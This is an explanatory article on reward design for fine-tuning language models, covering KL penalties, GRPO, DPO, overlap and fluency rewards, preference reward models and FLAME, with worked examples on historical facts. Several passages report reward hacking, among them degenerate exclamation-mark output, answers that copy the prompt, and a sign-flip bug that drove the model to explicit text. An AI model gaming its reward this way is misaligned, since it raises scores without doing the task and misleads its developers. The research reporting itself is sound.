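# Reward design for factual grounding and fluency in fine-tuning language models

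## How a reward shapes a language model, and what grounding and fluency mean

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking from the likely ones. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further to give the kind of answer they want. Much of this fine-tuning uses a reward, which is a number that a program or another model gives to each output. Training adjusts the model to raise this number. Reward design is the choice of what the number measures. A surface reward measures wording, style, format or overlap with a reference text, but not whether the text is true. A grounding reward depends on whether evidence supports the claims in the text. The choice matters a lot for a model that writes about history, because a paragraph can read well and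 still describe a battle that never happened.

### The reward loop

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage, developers collect prompts with good written answers and adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that set its probabilities) to make those answers more probable. Every example counts equally, and the model only imitates answers that already exist.

In reward-based training, the model, called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number, the reward. An update to the weights then makes the higher-scored answers more probable and the lower-scored ones less so, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained a Norwegian model this way with 128 prompts per step and eight answers to each. The simplest update computes the change in weights that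 would make each answer more probable and multiplies that change by the answer's reward.

The number can come from a fixed rule or from a language model with instructions to judge. It can also come from a reward model, which is a model that developers train to predict a judgement of quality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the probability of picking the first over the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training then lowers this loss over all the pairs:

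loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, it has in effect predicted the human choice with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the weights move further. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it doesn't mean that the answer is true. The reward model learns whatever led people to choose as they did.

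### The KL penalty

A policy trained to maximize a reward without any constraint soon stops producing ordinary language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded cheerful story continuations, using a classifier of Amazon reviews to compute the reward. Without a constraint, the policy produced strings of exclamation marks and repetitions of the word "easily", which the classifier scored highly.

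Their remedy, which is still standard, is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before the reward came in:

penalized reward = r − β × log( policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of the answer )

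The coefficient β scales the penalty for departing from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is about 0.23 for an answer that the policy makes ten times as probable as the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

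The penalty protects fluency reasonably well because the reference model writes fluently, but it does little to make the output true. If the reference model already gave a false date a high probability, the policy can keep producing that date without being penalized.

### One step of GRPO

Rewards need a baseline, because a score of 0.7 is good on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this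 kind as the de facto standard for training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

If four answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean reward is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.224. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

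| Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the last two. The first and last answers have three times the weight of the middle two. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push any token's probability too far in one step. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

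Some software divides the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives a standard deviation of 0.258 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all matters more. With the division, rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce exactly the same advantages as the four above, so small and possibly random differences in scores affect training as much as large ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards prompts with little variation. It also describes a drawback of removing the division, which is that prompts on which nearly every answer fails and a few succeed then count for less, though the model may have the most to learn from them. Chen and colleagues leave the division out, so the four advantages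 would be +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3.

The update is the same whether the four scores measure accurate dates, elegant sentences or resemblance to a textbook. If the answer that scored 0.9 contains an invented treaty, the tokens that name the treaty get +1.34, like every other token in that answer. Even if all four answers contain an invented treaty, two of them still score above average, so the update favors them. A reward that ignores truth can therefore make the model invent facts more often.

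Ziegler and colleagues produced an extreme case by accident. A change to their code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favored the lowest-rated output while keeping the text natural. Because they had told their raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the policy learned to write only those, even from innocent openings. Nobody stopped the run because the team was asleep until it finished.

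### Preference optimization without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, lets developers who already have preference pairs skip the separate reward model and the sampling loop. It starts from the known result that the best policy under the KL-penalized objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, an answer that has a reward 0.2 higher than another's becomes about 7.4 times as probable, relative to that other answer, as it was under the reference model.

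The same equation, read backwards, gives the reward in terms of the policy. It equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and the prompt term cancels, since only differences count there. What remains contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)] − β log[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)] )

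Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

In DPO, preference pairs take the place of an explicit reward, and they can reflect any preference. Chen and colleagues, who used DPO as a baseline, sampled ten answers to each prompt and looked for the pair with the widest gap in the share of supported claims. The same formula would apply to pairs that readers had chosen for style.

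### Fluency, factuality and faithfulness

Samuel and colleagues define fluency as the quality that makes text natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it, and say it is independent of factual accuracy. Accuracy can mean either factuality, which is agreement with evidence about the world, or faithfulness, which is support by the documents the model was working from. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this division, but notes that some researchers treat the source document as the only "fact" that counts, in which case the two words mean the same thing.

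One sentence about the Great Fire of London shows how all three differ. The fire began in September 1666. Suppose a model has to rewrite a school handout that misprints the year: "The Great Fire of London began in a bakery in Pudding Lane in September 1665."

| What the model writes | Fluent | Factual | Faithful to the handout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Fire of London began in a tannery in Southwark in June 1671. | yes | no | no |
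| Great Fire London it begin in bakery of the Pudding Lane at September 1666. | no | yes | no |
| Great Fire London it begin in bakery of the Pudding Lane at September 1665. | no | no | yes |
| The Great Fire of London began in a bakery in Pudding Lane in September 1665. | yes | no | yes |
| The Great Fire of London began in a bakery in Pudding Lane one September. | yes | yes | yes |

The fourth row is difficult for reward designers because the sentence reads well and matches its source in every detail but gives the wrong year. Sources do contain such errors. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that the search engine PerplexityAI had credited an Indian film-maker with several debut-director awards for one film, as did a sentence in his Wikipedia article, although a table in the same article correctly listed only one. The last row satisfies every standard by leaving the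 year out.

Conversely, a statement can be true but unsupported by the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BBC article reporting that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, a date that appeared nowhere in the article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and another model's called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", though both summaries were fluent. Across 500 articles, annotators found unsupported material in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the material the models had added from outside the article was wrong. The models were small by present standards and the rates are out of date, but they explain why many researchers came to treat any unsupported addition as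 suspect.

That suspicion does harm when the additions are true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two standards for short question answering. An answer fails on faithfulness if the reference answer doesn't support every claim in it. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and untrue. An answer that names Thomas Farriner as the baker of Pudding Lane therefore fails on faithfulness, because the handout doesn't mention him, but passes on factual correctness. The team compared automatic judges with human labels for factual correctness on 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with the humans improved when judges were instructed to assess correctness instead of faithfulness. The factual correctness test still assumes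 that the reference is right, so a correct answer of 1666 would fail if the reference wrongly gave 1665.

Papers still use terms such as "factual" and "hallucination" inconsistently. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) defines a factual summary as one consistent with its source document, which is usually called faithfulness. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves "hallucination" for conflict with the user's input or the training data, so a model that repeats outdated training data is wrong but not hallucinating. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition has to specify what counts as true for the task, which part of that the model could see, and how to settle conflicts between sources. Settling conflicts is often the hardest of these for historical writing, because honest sources disagree.

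Fabrication is a narrower term than any of these. It means a specific claim, stated as fact, that has no basis in the sources or the record. The tannery in Southwark and Zac Goldwin are both fabrications. The year 1665 is an error but not a fabrication, because it was copied from a bad handout.

### Factual precision

To turn accuracy into a number, Min and colleagues split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a chosen body of knowledge. Factual precision is the share that passes:

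factual precision = supported claims / all claims in the text

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the same two steps of extracting claims and then validating them. The verifier is the person, program or model that decides whether a claim is supported. Splitting sentences into claims matters because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. In biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts and about 40% of sentences mixed the two kinds, so a single verdict per sentence would have lost much of the information. Precision against Wikipedia was 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine.

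The handout's sentence about the fire contains four claims: a bakery, Pudding Lane, September and 1665. Checked against a sound history of London, its precision is three out of four, or 75%. Checked against the handout, it is 100%. Min and colleagues deliberately made precision depend on the source, so it measures only whether a given source supports each claim. They also assume that whether a source supports a claim is not open to debate, that every claim counts equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. Much historical writing fits them less well, and equal weighting means that an invented treaty lowers the score no more than a misnamed street.

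Precision also does not measure what a text omits. The version of the sentence without a year has three claims, all supported, and scores 100% against either source. Min and colleagues average only over the prompts a model answers, and they warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or writing fewer facts. Chen and colleagues point out that one correct fact earns the same perfect precision as fifty and is far easier to produce.

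## Rewards computed from the wording

Comparing an answer's wording with a reference text takes only a short program, while checking its claims one by one takes a source, a verifier and a good deal of computing time. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that one such comparison ran up to 48 times as fast as an eight-billion-parameter reward model. This speed matters because a single training run can involve tens of thousands of answers.

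### Overlap with a reference

ROUGE-L, a score that researchers first used for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has L words, then:

precision = L / words in the answer

recall = L / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of an answer's words that match the reference in order, so it doesn't measure whether the answer's claims are supported. Suppose the correct reference is "Shadow play originated in the Western Han Dynasty". An answer that replaces "Western" with "Eastern" matches seven of the eight words. Its precision and recall are both 7/8, so its ROUGE-L is 0.875, although the Eastern Han began in AD 25, after the Western Han had fallen. The correct answer "It began under the Western Han" matches three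 words, "the Western Han". Its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/8, so its ROUGE-L is about 0.43. If these two answers made up a GRPO group, the false one would get an advantage of +1 and the true one −1.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

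BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the answer. For the "Eastern" sentence, the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, which gives a BLEU of 0.59.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow play never originated in the Western Han Dynasty | no | 0.94 | 0.66 |
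| Shadow play originated in the Eastern Han Dynasty | no | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Shadow play originated in the Western Han Dynasty when Emperor Wu opened forty theatres | no, the theatres are invented | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| It began under the Western Han | yes | 0.43 | 0 |

The flat denial scores highest. The correct paraphrase gets a BLEU of zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference, though Chang and colleagues, like many others, smooth the formula to avoid such zeros. The invented theatres lower the third answer's score, but a true clause of the same length that wasn't in the reference would have lowered it by the same amount. Developers have still used ROUGE-L and a keyword reward to train a model on intangible heritage (see "Rewards for historical text").

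The same weakness appears with real answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE, at its usual cut-off of 0.3, with human labels of factual correctness. Answers that scored below the cut-off were usually wrong, but many wrong answers scored above it. A language model acting as judge caught far more of the errors. All three false sentences in the table score well above the cut-off.

### Embeddings, perplexity and readability

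Embedding similarity is meant to reward shared meaning instead of shared words. An encoder turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. BERTScore compares individual words in the same way, using vectors that depend on each word's context. The paraphrase scores better under these methods because "began" and "originated" have similar vectors. But "Western" and "Eastern" also have similar vectors, because they appear in the same kinds of sentence, so the wrong dynasty still lowers the score only slightly.

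Embedding scores can also be very close together. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tested four ready-made encoders on passages from novels. On average, two passages by the same author scored at most 0.07 higher than two by different authors. Gaps that small are a problem when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

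Perplexity needs no reference. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a fluency reward would favor lower values. Suppose that the scoring model gives "Western" a probability of 0.3 and "Eastern" 0.2, treats each word as one token and gives the rest of the sentence the same probabilities either way. The false sentence then has a perplexity only 5% higher than the true one, since 1.5^(1/8) is about 1.05. If the scoring model had given "Eastern" the higher probability, the false sentence would have received the higher reward. Rare but accurate names raise perplexity, while stock phrases and repetition lower it, so this reward is a poor incentive for a model that writes about little-known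 people and places.

Readability formulas use even less information. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade that a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The "Western" and "Eastern" sentences both have eight words and sixteen syllables, so both score at grade 11.1. "It began under the Western Han" scores 4.5. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports only a limited correlation between changes in this score and people's ratings of how easy a text is to understand. The project therefore used one language model to rate readability and another to look for lost or distorted content. The second model's error score gives a distortion that makes the text untrue a weight of 4 and a minor loss of fidelity a weight of 1. The project used these scores to guide rewrites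 of a prompt, not to train a policy. A policy that learns to simplify needs the same second check, because leaving out a qualification is often the quickest way to shorten a sentence. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) had already applied reinforcement learning to simplifying scholarly writing, on the grounds that good pairs of difficult and simple texts are scarce or expensive and that the "simple" versions are often barely easier to read.

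Format checks are the simplest surface rewards. Liu and colleagues wanted stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words that ended with the line "THE END". Their check gives 1 for 1,200 to 1,600 words, w/1,200 for a story of w words between 500 and 1,200, and 0 for anything shorter. Above 1,600 words it gives 1 − √((w − 1,600)/1,500). A story of 900 words gets 0.75 and one of 1,700 gets 0.74. A story without the closing line gets 0. Once all the stories in a GRPO group get the full reward, the check adds the same number to each reward and no longer affects the advantages.

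### Training a model to write like Mark Twain

The format check was a small part of a larger experiment in which Liu and colleagues wanted a model with eight billion parameters to write stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. To judge style, they trained an encoder on pairs of passages from 978 books by 489 authors, taken from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The target similarity was 1 for passages from different books by the same author and 0 for passages by different authors. Both passages in a pair came from the same subject category, such as adventure stories, to make it harder for the encoder to succeed by recognizing the topic.

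For targets between 0 and 1, another language model rewrote some of the sentences in the two passages. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of sentences it rewrote in each, the target is ((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))², rounded to the nearest tenth. With 30% of each passage rewritten, the target is 0.7. Graded targets matter because the policy's first imitations are poor, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce if the judge gave them all zero. Training widened the average gap between same-author and different-author pairs to 0.41 for the encoder the team chose.

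They then trained one policy per author with GRPO. For each prompt the policy wrote 16 stories to a given plot, and the judge compared each with a passage from the target book, which for Twain was *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. The composite reward was:

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

Completeness is the format check. For content, another language model gives a rating from 1 to 9 that covers coherence, characterization and readability. The team rescaled this rating to run from 0 to 0.9.

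On new plots, the style score averaged 0.893, with 0.984 for Austen, 0.962 for Twain, 0.819 for Hardy and 0.807 for Dickens. The much larger GPT-oss-120B, prompted without examples, scored 0.663 for Twain and 0.370 for Dickens. Liu and colleagues suggest that mixed language, such as Dickens's French phrases and Hardy's dialect, is harder to imitate.

The same judge supplied the reward and scored the test stories, so the scores show that GRPO raised the reward but not that a reader would take the stories for Austen's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, which began as a search encoder, may still respond to vocabulary and subject matter as well as style.

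The weights also let a story make up for lost coherence by sounding slightly more like Twain. A rise of 0.05 in style similarity adds about 0.03 to the reward, which offsets the loss of one point on the nine-point content scale. The main results include only style scores, so they don't show how often the policies traded coherence for style. Liu and colleagues warn that their fixed set of 50 plots can encourage repeated high-scoring structures, such as similar openings. They also found that a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0005) worked best.

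This reward doesn't measure factual accuracy. The judge compares each story with a passage that has a different plot, so the passage can't confirm or contradict the story's events. That is reasonable for fiction, including stories from the Dickens policy, which learned from *A Tale of Two Cities*, a novel about the French Revolution. But the same reward applied to history writing would have no term for whether the text gave the correct year for the fall of the Bastille, 1789.

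### An attention reward that led to copying

*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) describes a model trained to play a patient with a substance use disorder so that novice counselors could practice. Each prompt contained a task description, a patient history, a counselor's question and a psychological feature for the answer to express, such as a coping strategy. To keep answers focused on the feature and the question, the researchers rewarded attention, the internal weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one.

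Let F be the share of attention that falls on the feature and Q the share that falls on the question, out of all the attention on the four parts of the prompt. The reward is:

attention reward = 0.9 × ( 0.6F + 0.4Q + 0.6 × F^0.6 × Q^0.4 + density bonus )

The product is large only when both parts receive attention, and the density bonus grows when attention per token is higher in those parts than in the rest of the prompt. A separate length reward rises from −1 for answers of up to 30 words to +1 at 130 words. Naduvilakandy and colleagues describe it as penalizing verbosity, but the formula gives +1 to any answer longer than 130 words.

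They then trained versions of the model with parts of the reward removed and computed ROUGE-L between each answer and its prompt. A high score here means the answer repeats the prompt.

| Reward | ROUGE-L with the feature | ROUGE-L with the question | Answers under 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the feature only | 0.533 | 0.025 | 98.4% |
| Attention to the question only | 0.020 | 0.611 | 94.7% |
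| Length only | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0% |
| Attention and length combined | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0% |

The team read the answers from the two attention-only versions and found that many repeated the feature or the question almost word for word. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Copying easily earns a high attention score, probably because a model has to attend to a phrase to repeat it. The combined reward avoided the copying, but so did the length reward alone, and their overlap scores were nearly the same. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the attention reward contributed.

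Judging quality by overlap with the prompt would have ranked one of the two copying models best. A history model rewarded for overlap with the documents in its prompt could likewise earn its reward by copying them.

### Fluency without a fluency reward

A factually sound answer in broken Norwegian is of limited use to readers. Samuel and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied how to keep a model fluent while a reward improves other things. Their policy learned fluent Norwegian from native text before they applied the reward. The reward came from Mistral Nemo, a general-purpose model whose Norwegian is poor. It graded the overall quality of each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and conciseness, with a good English answer for comparison. Its instructions did not target fluency.

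Five native speakers then compared 300 pairs of answers for fluency. Counting ties as half, the policy won 67.5% of its comparisons with a model trained on machine-translated answers and 91.8% of those with Mistral Nemo, the judge used to train it. The result held in training runs with other judges. On an automatic fluency scale from 0 to 100, eight judges ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, while the policies trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was close to zero (0.067).

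Samuel and colleagues think this happens because the training is on-policy: the model learns only from its own answers, which are already fluent. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers made fluency decline as training went on. Even 1,000 translated examples before the reward stage lowered the final score from 94.2 to 91.0.

The automatic scale came from a fluency reward model, which the team used for measurement and not for training. It was trained on pairs of sentences in which one was better Norwegian than the other. Each pair was either a language learner's sentence and its correction, or an original sentence and a version translated into English and back. Where the native speakers had a clear preference, the model's scores matched it in 85.5% of cases, slightly more often than the individual speakers' judgments did (83.2%). The model measures the quality of the wording well, but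 its training pairs would not teach it to prefer a correct date to a wrong one.

These results help explain why the study defines fluency as independent of accuracy. In its experiments, fluency came from the native text and persisted with every judge used, while the judge's criteria concerned content. A team that starts from a fluent model and trains on-policy may therefore not need a fluency reward and can reward content instead. The study did not measure factual precision, so it provides no evidence that the fluent answers were more accurate.

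### When overlap tracks correctness

Overlap predicts human preferences better than the shadow-play example suggests. Chang and colleagues used BLEU to predict users' choices in about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two models. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters reached 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures), and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is lower than always choosing the longer answer.

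Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's responses had overlapped least with the references. A seven-billion-parameter model's average score on four instruction-following tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6. The same training gave 45.9 with a reward model and 35.3 with random rewards. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had been unstable and had degraded the text. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms.

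Factuality also improved, even though the BLEU reward does not check claims. On two sets of questions, including the history set AskHistorians, an automatic scorer that checks individual claims rated the BLEU-trained model above both the supervised model and the model trained with a reward model. On a third set, the BLEU-trained model matched the model trained with a reward model. The scorer measures whether claims are accurate, not whether they answer the question, and the comparison did not include a grounding reward.

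One of their examples suggests why rewarding word overlap can work. A user asked for the world population in 2000, and the reference contained the figure 6.1 billion. The answer with that figure got a BLEU score of 0.18, while the one that gave 6.955 billion got 0.10. When two answers differ in substance, the correct one often shares more words with a good reference, because names, numbers and technical terms have few synonyms. Overlap fails when a false answer copies the reference's phrasing but changes one decisive word, or when a true answer uses different phrasing.

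Additional references help when a correct answer is phrased differently. BLEU accepts a match with any reference, so adding "It began under the Western Han" as a second reference for the shadow-play question raises that answer's score from 0 to 1. The "Eastern" sentence stays at 0.59, so the correct answer now scores higher. A third phrasing, such as "Its origins lie in the Western Han period", would still score poorly.

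Overlap with a reference answer is a reasonable stand-in for correctness when the answer is a name, a date or another short string with few acceptable forms, or when several good references cover the likely phrasings. The references must also be correct and must not appear in the prompt, where the policy could copy them. Overlap is less suitable for a long account of why a dynasty fell, because there are many sound explanations and a single reference would penalize most of them.

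## Reward models trained on preferences

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers, hoping to capture overall quality, including accuracy. But the reward model learns only from which answer the judges chose, and judges who can't check a claim have to rely on something else, such as how detailed the answer is or how confident it sounds.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences to fine-tune a language model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Hired labelers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. After about 60,000 such choices, the policy mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The model's design did not favor copying, but the team had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, not copying, and a copied sentence is usually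 accurate.

In this case, copying helped keep the summaries faithful to the source. The researchers themselves checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying policy's summaries were faithful in 26 of the Reddit cases and 29 of the news cases. A model with supervised fine-tuning, which paraphrased more, was faithful in 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or running sentences together.

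Ziegler and colleagues worried more about how strongly labelers liked the copies. Labelers preferred them to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, 97% and 89% of the time. The team suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick, and that the reward model had learned to do the same. Those labelers could compare each summary with its source. When a policy writes from memory, labelers have no source text to compare with, and the remaining shortcuts are to judge by length, detail and tone.

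### How unchecked detail earns a higher score

Suppose that labelers compare pairs of answers about little-known sieges. In each pair one answer is short and correct, and the other adds an invented number of dead. The labelers spot the invention in 20% of pairs and then always choose the correct answer. In the other 80% they choose the more detailed answer 70% of the time. The false answer therefore wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting difference in score is:

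r(false) − r(correct) = log(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective makes the false answer about eleven times as probable, relative to the correct one, as the reference model does. More comparisons of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.24 reward gap. Although the labelers never choose an answer they know to be false, they would have to catch more than 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 29%, of the inventions for the correct answers to score higher.

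### FLAME: false claims from both stages of training

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) traced false claims to supervised fine-tuning as well as to the reward. They had a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 write biographies from memory and measured their factual precision. To get better training examples, they gave the same model a search tool, which raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But a model fine-tuned on these more accurate biographies had a precision of 35.7%, lower than the 37.9% of a model fine-tuned on biographies written without search.

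DPO widened the gap. With search-assisted biographies as the preferred answers and unassisted ones as the rejected answers, factual precision dropped to 23.5%, with an average of 34.9 false claims per biography. Precision rose to 41.6% when both answers came from the unassisted model and the more factually precise one was preferred. Lin and colleagues think the search-assisted text contained facts the model didn't know, and that imitating it encouraged the model to make claims beyond its knowledge (see "Why a reward that ignores truth can increase fabrication").

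The next experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and general instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 prompts with human answers lowered biography precision to 44.7%, from 53.1% for the original model prompted with a few examples. For the reward stage, the fine-tuned model rated how well its own answers followed the instruction, without a source to consult, and these ratings determined the preference pairs for DPO.

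This second stage succeeded by the usual measure, as the new model beat the supervised one 72.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its biographies were 22% longer and contained, on average, 3.5 more correct claims and 8.2 more false ones. About 70% of the net increase in claims was therefore false, and precision fell to 42.3%. The number of false claims also rose on two other sets of factual questions, but on one of these, correct claims increased faster and precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. The reward consistently led to more claims, and its effect on precision probably depended on how much the model had learned about the subject.

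FLAME changes both the supervised fine-tuning and DPO stages. The model first sorts prompts into those that need a factual answer and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual prompts, supervised fine-tuning uses answers sampled from the original model instead of human ones, which keeps out facts unfamiliar to the model. The DPO stage keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds factuality pairs for the factual prompts. A separate factuality reward model computes the factual precision of four answers against retrieved text. The answers with the highest and lowest precision form a pair, unless their instruction-following ratings differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This exception keeps a large difference in helpfulness from being mistaken for one in accuracy.

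| Supervised stage | DPO pairs | Biography precision | Correct / false claims per biography | Win rate against the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary (the standard model) | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard | Factuality only | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Standard | Both | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Factuality-aware | Ordinary | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
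| Factuality-aware | Both (FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

The full method raised precision by 5.6 points without reducing helpfulness. Changing the supervised stage alone raised it by 4.0 points, so a team that looks only at the reward may miss much of the problem. Training on factuality pairs alone removed the most false claims, but it also removed correct ones and made the answers less helpful. Sorting the prompts also mattered, because when the team made factuality pairs for every prompt, including requests for stories, the win rate of one version fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

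FLAME reduced errors partly by writing less about obscure people. Asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. More than half of the claims in FLAME's biographies were still false, and its precision stayed below the original model's 53.1%. The factuality reward and the test use much the same procedure, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that procedure. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had much more preference training, followed the same pattern. It beat the standard model 66.2% of the time and had a biography precision of 33.2%. All of these rates are for models from 2023, not current ones.

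### Biases in current reward models

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. It used school math problems, because a correct solution can be padded and remain correct. The correct solutions averaged 171 words when concise and 477 when padded, and the incorrect ones averaged 184. The oldest model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one far more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a concise incorrect solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected.

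The bias towards confidence was more consistent. All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. Adding such a hedge to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This matters for historical writing, where an honest answer is often uncertain. A policy that gives one firm date for a disputed event would tend to score higher with these reward models than one that mentions the dispute.

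Fein and colleagues also added a user's suggestion to questions that each reward model otherwise got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The reward models' scores correlated weakly with how typical the wording was of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

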